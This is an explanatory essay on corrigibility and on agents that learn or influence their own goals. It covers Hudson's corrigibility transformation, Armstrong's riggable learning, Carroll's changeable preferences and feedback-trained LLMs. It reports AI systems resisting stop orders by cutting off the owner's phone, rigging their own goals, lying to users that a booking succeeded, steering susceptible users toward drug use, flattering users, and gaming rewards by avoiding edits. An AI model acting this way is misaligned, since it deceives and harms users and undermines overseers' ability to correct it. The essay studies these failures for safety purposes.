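Hudson (2025) tries to remove an agent's motive for resisting orders to stop by rewriting its goal (*Corrigibility Transformation*). Suppose selling the house is worth 10 to the agent if it refuses any order to stop, and 6 if it accepts such orders. Selling is worth 9 if the agent first spends time disconnecting the owner's phone so that no order can arrive. An agent that has to obey orders would therefore disconnect the phone.

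Under Hudson's rule, the agent receives its reward as soon as it chooses an action. The reward is what the action would have been worth if the agent had refused all corrections, plus a small bonus for accepting them. With a bonus of 0.1, selling directly while accepting orders earns 10.1, and disconnecting the phone first earns at most 9.1. The agent therefore sells directly and stops if the owner tells it to. Because it maximises only the immediate reward, it gains nothing by protecting its goal for the future.

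The rule works with almost any goal and doesn't require the agent to be unsure of anything. In small simulated environments, it led agents to accept shutdown where ordinary training had not. Language models with a version of the rule in their prompts were also much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down. The rule doesn't discourage an agent from blocking corrections when it can do so without giving anything up, so developers have to make sure that every way of blocking them requires at least a small sacrifice. It also doesn't fix a bad goal. The agent would still sell a house that the owner wanted to keep, unless someone noticed in time and told it to stop.

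## How continued learning can let the agent influence what it learns

An agent that acts while it is still learning its goal may be able to influence what it learns. If some answers would give it an easier goal, it has an incentive to bring about those answers. This incentive is probably the strongest reason to finish learning before acting.

Suppose plan Y in the three-plan example is worth 7 instead of 10 to an owner who wants to keep the house. The agent can ask a fair question, which the owner always answers correctly, or a leading question, to which the owner always replies "sell". If the agent's goal is whatever the answer implies, the fair question is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.7 and the leading question is worth 10. The agent therefore asks the leading question and sells, even though the true expected value of selling is still 0.

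### Riggable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a learning process as a rule that gives each possible reward function a probability, based on everything the agent has done and seen. A process is riggable if the agent can change the average reward function it expects to end up with by choosing a different policy, and unriggable otherwise. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't alter, and the agent's observations only help it learn those facts.

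Their example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal that parent names. The child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if banking is the goal, and a reward of 1 for becoming a doctor if medicine is the goal.

| What the child knows about the parents | Learning process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks the goal by picking the parent |
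| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are the same with either parent, but the choice of parent matters when they disagree |
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |

In the riggable case, the child would ask the mother even if doing so reduced its score by 1 point under both goals, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than the 1 point it would get after asking the father. Asking her makes the child worse off under either goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to this kind of certain loss under some reassignment of goals to answers, and that no unriggable process does.

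An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can arrange for its goal to be that the other side wins. White winning and black winning are still equally likely to be the goal, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

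Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid containing the two parents, some money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. In one version, both parents always said "doctor", but an agent that hadn't asked kept a goal that was half banker and half doctor. Going straight for the money scored 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 on this mixed goal. Asking the nearer parent and then fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.7, so the agent never asked, and its true reward was −0.1.

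Unlike an agent learning about a fixed preference, this one couldn't ignore the answer, because hearing it would have changed its goal.

### Treating answers as evidence about a fixed fact

In an uninfluenceable process, the probability of a reward function R is

P(R given the history) = Σ P(R given the world) × P(the world given the history)

where the sum runs over all the ways the world might be. The designer fixes the first factor in advance. The agent's experience affects only the second, which changes by Bayes' rule, as it would if the agent were trying to find out someone's age.

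An agent that updates this way can't expect to move its beliefs in a particular direction, even though it can expect to learn something. In the original three-plan example, one question moves the probability of hypothesis 1 to either 98.8% or 50%. The average, weighted by how likely each result is, is 90%, which is where the probability started. If the agent knows that a leading question always gets the answer "sell", that answer leaves the probability at 90%, so the agent would still rent out the house for a value of 6. The fair question is worth 9.7, so the agent asks that one.

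Most of the elicitation methods described earlier are of this kind, since they assume that the person's preferences are fixed and that answers are evidence about those preferences. An agent using them can still reach a false conclusion if it wrongly believes that leading questions are reliable, but it has no reason to aim for one.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by setting the agent's goal to whatever it would have learned under some fixed default policy. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own.

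On the grid, the default policy was to walk to the mother, so the right goal was whatever she would say. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected a reward of 5.2, but its true reward was 2.45 because the mother sometimes disagreed with him. The counterfactual agent walked further to ask the mother and got a reward of 5.0.

The method requires someone to define, before the agent starts, exactly what counts as asking and whose answer counts. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Ruling out such changes conflicts with the main argument for keeping the agent uncertain, which is that people should be able to correct it when they notice a mistake.

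### When the agent changes the person

An uninfluenceable process also needs the fact being learned to stay fixed, and people's preferences may change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models an agent whose actions can change the preferences it serves. In one example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. At first he hates them and would rate seeing one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who rates each further one at +100. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three rounds ahead, because the total over three rounds is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

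Whether the system has served Bob well depends on which version of his preferences we use to judge it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making this choice and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system may turn people into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
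| The person at the start | Early preferences get locked in, even if the later person is miserable |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help them grow beyond that, and may still influence them |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their natural development unchanged | The system may be unable to do much at all |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait and other quick tricks still pay, and the system becomes less capable |
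| One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still push the person away from it |
| Every version, each of which must prefer the system's policy to inaction | Inaction may be the only acceptable policy |

A system can still have an incentive to change a person even if it judges outcomes by that person's initial preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, even though he rates every day at −10.

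Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe influence that most people would welcome. Someone might hate the first month of piano lessons and later be glad of them. A formula based only on ratings before and after would give the same result for this person as for Bob, so it can't be used to forbid harmful influence and allow the rest. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without having a theory of which self should count.

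### Training on users' reactions

Developers can train language models on user feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a safety-trained model, then repeatedly collected feedback on its conversations and retrained it.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to tell users, who had no way to check, that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who rewarded it for doing so. It did this even when only 2% of users were susceptible. It used some background on each user to identify the susceptible ones, and behaved well towards the others.

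The researchers then tried to prevent this by adding safety data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training material. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as the original model's.

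Because language models played all the users, these experiments can't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated reactions are unrealistic. This is less of a problem for the 2% result, since that result requires only a few susceptible people.

OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. Because several changes happened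 at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from user feedback.

Flattery can also arise without such feedback. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured flattery at each stage of training in three open models. Before any preference training, the models' scores on tests of flattery were already at least 92% of their scores afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. However, these models learned from existing datasets, not from live users' reactions to their own answers.

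Companies that have used live feedback report both benefits and exploits. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the software company Cursor trains a coding model on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The share of the model's edits that users kept rose by 2.28% from the previous version, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. But the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team changed the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer and fewer edits.

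Thumbs-up data can have the opposite effect. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chatbot over successive versions, reports that users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer. A reward model trained on this data therefore favoured long answers over questions. After an unsuccessful version, the developers stopped using such signals as a direct target and used them only to help rank candidate answers. Live feedback can therefore teach a model to ask too many or too few questions, for reasons unrelated to what it needs to know.

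Some exploits are merely silly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers trained a chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, which users had often given to affectionate farewells. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with a moderate weight on this signal, and to 2.8% with a heavier one.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each exploit soon shows up and becomes a bug report. This is plausible for code, which either works or doesn't, but less convincing for advice, since the simulated users who received harmful encouragement were pleased with it.

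### Freezing the objective and revising it between versions

A developer can pause learning and fix the objective while training and releasing a system, then revise the objective for the next version using evidence that the system's training did not target. While the objective is fixed, the system can't earn more reward by changing it.

Keeping a system unchanged between updates does not stop it from learning to influence its feedback. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, each version of the model stayed the same while it collected feedback, and Cursor's versions also stay the same for a few hours. The problem comes from training the next version to increase the same feedback, which over many rounds selects for whatever gets a good reaction, including manipulation.

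The evidence used to approve a new version therefore has to be different from the evidence used to train it. Suppose a new chatbot learns to manipulate 2% of its users, and the share of those users who approve of it rises from 20% to 90%. If approval among other users stays the same, overall approval rises by 1.4 percentage points, and a test based on approval would favour the manipulative version. A reviewer who read conversations with 100 randomly chosen users would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one manipulated user's conversation. But the reviewer would still have to recognise the manipulation, which is harder when it is as subtle as talking someone out of a booking.

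Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, a trial with a small number of users went well, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

OpenAI also revises its written objective. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI promised to keep updating the document based on feedback and lessons from serving users. An October 2026 revision, explained in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

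Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against models that seek immediate approval and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's later opinion as a decision the user has already made. In the choice Carroll and colleagues describe, this leaves the judgement with the user's present self, after some help thinking it over. The model can still influence the user by choosing what to point out.

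Because OpenAI writes the Spec, a model can't change it by collecting more approval from users. People can compare many kinds of evidence before revising it, and outsiders can examine the result. Mowshowitz, for example, noticed that users can now override a rule about controlling side effects, and regretted the change.

### What a frozen objective leaves exposed

A written objective works only as well as the training that puts it into practice. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery when the company released the GPT-4o update, but the release process included no test for it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully follow the new version of the Spec either.

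Any mistake in the objective lasts until the next revision. Periodically replacing an incomplete proxy helps only if the agent can't do much damage between replacements. The person's preferences may also change. If the owner's wishes have the same 1% chance of switching each month as in the earlier example, an agent that was 98.8% sure at the start should value the sale at about −1.7 a year later, but would still value it at 8.78 if its beliefs were frozen.

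Freezing the general rules doesn't stop a model from learning about individual users. The revised Spec has a new subsection on using conversations and memories to work out what people intend and prefer. Such learning makes the model more useful, but it also provides the kind of information that the model in Williams and colleagues' experiments used to single out susceptible users. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI reported that memory sometimes worsened the effects of flattery.

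The current version may also have changed the people who judge it. Carroll and colleagues warn that regular retraining may not undo a locked-in preference, because the person may express it again. If a developer asked Bob after his conversion how to improve the recommender, he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

A developer could also ask people who have never used the system, much as the counterfactual agent tries to learn what someone would have written if nobody had switched it on. Such people are harder to find once a system is popular. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time of the update. People who avoid a system may also want different things from those who use it.
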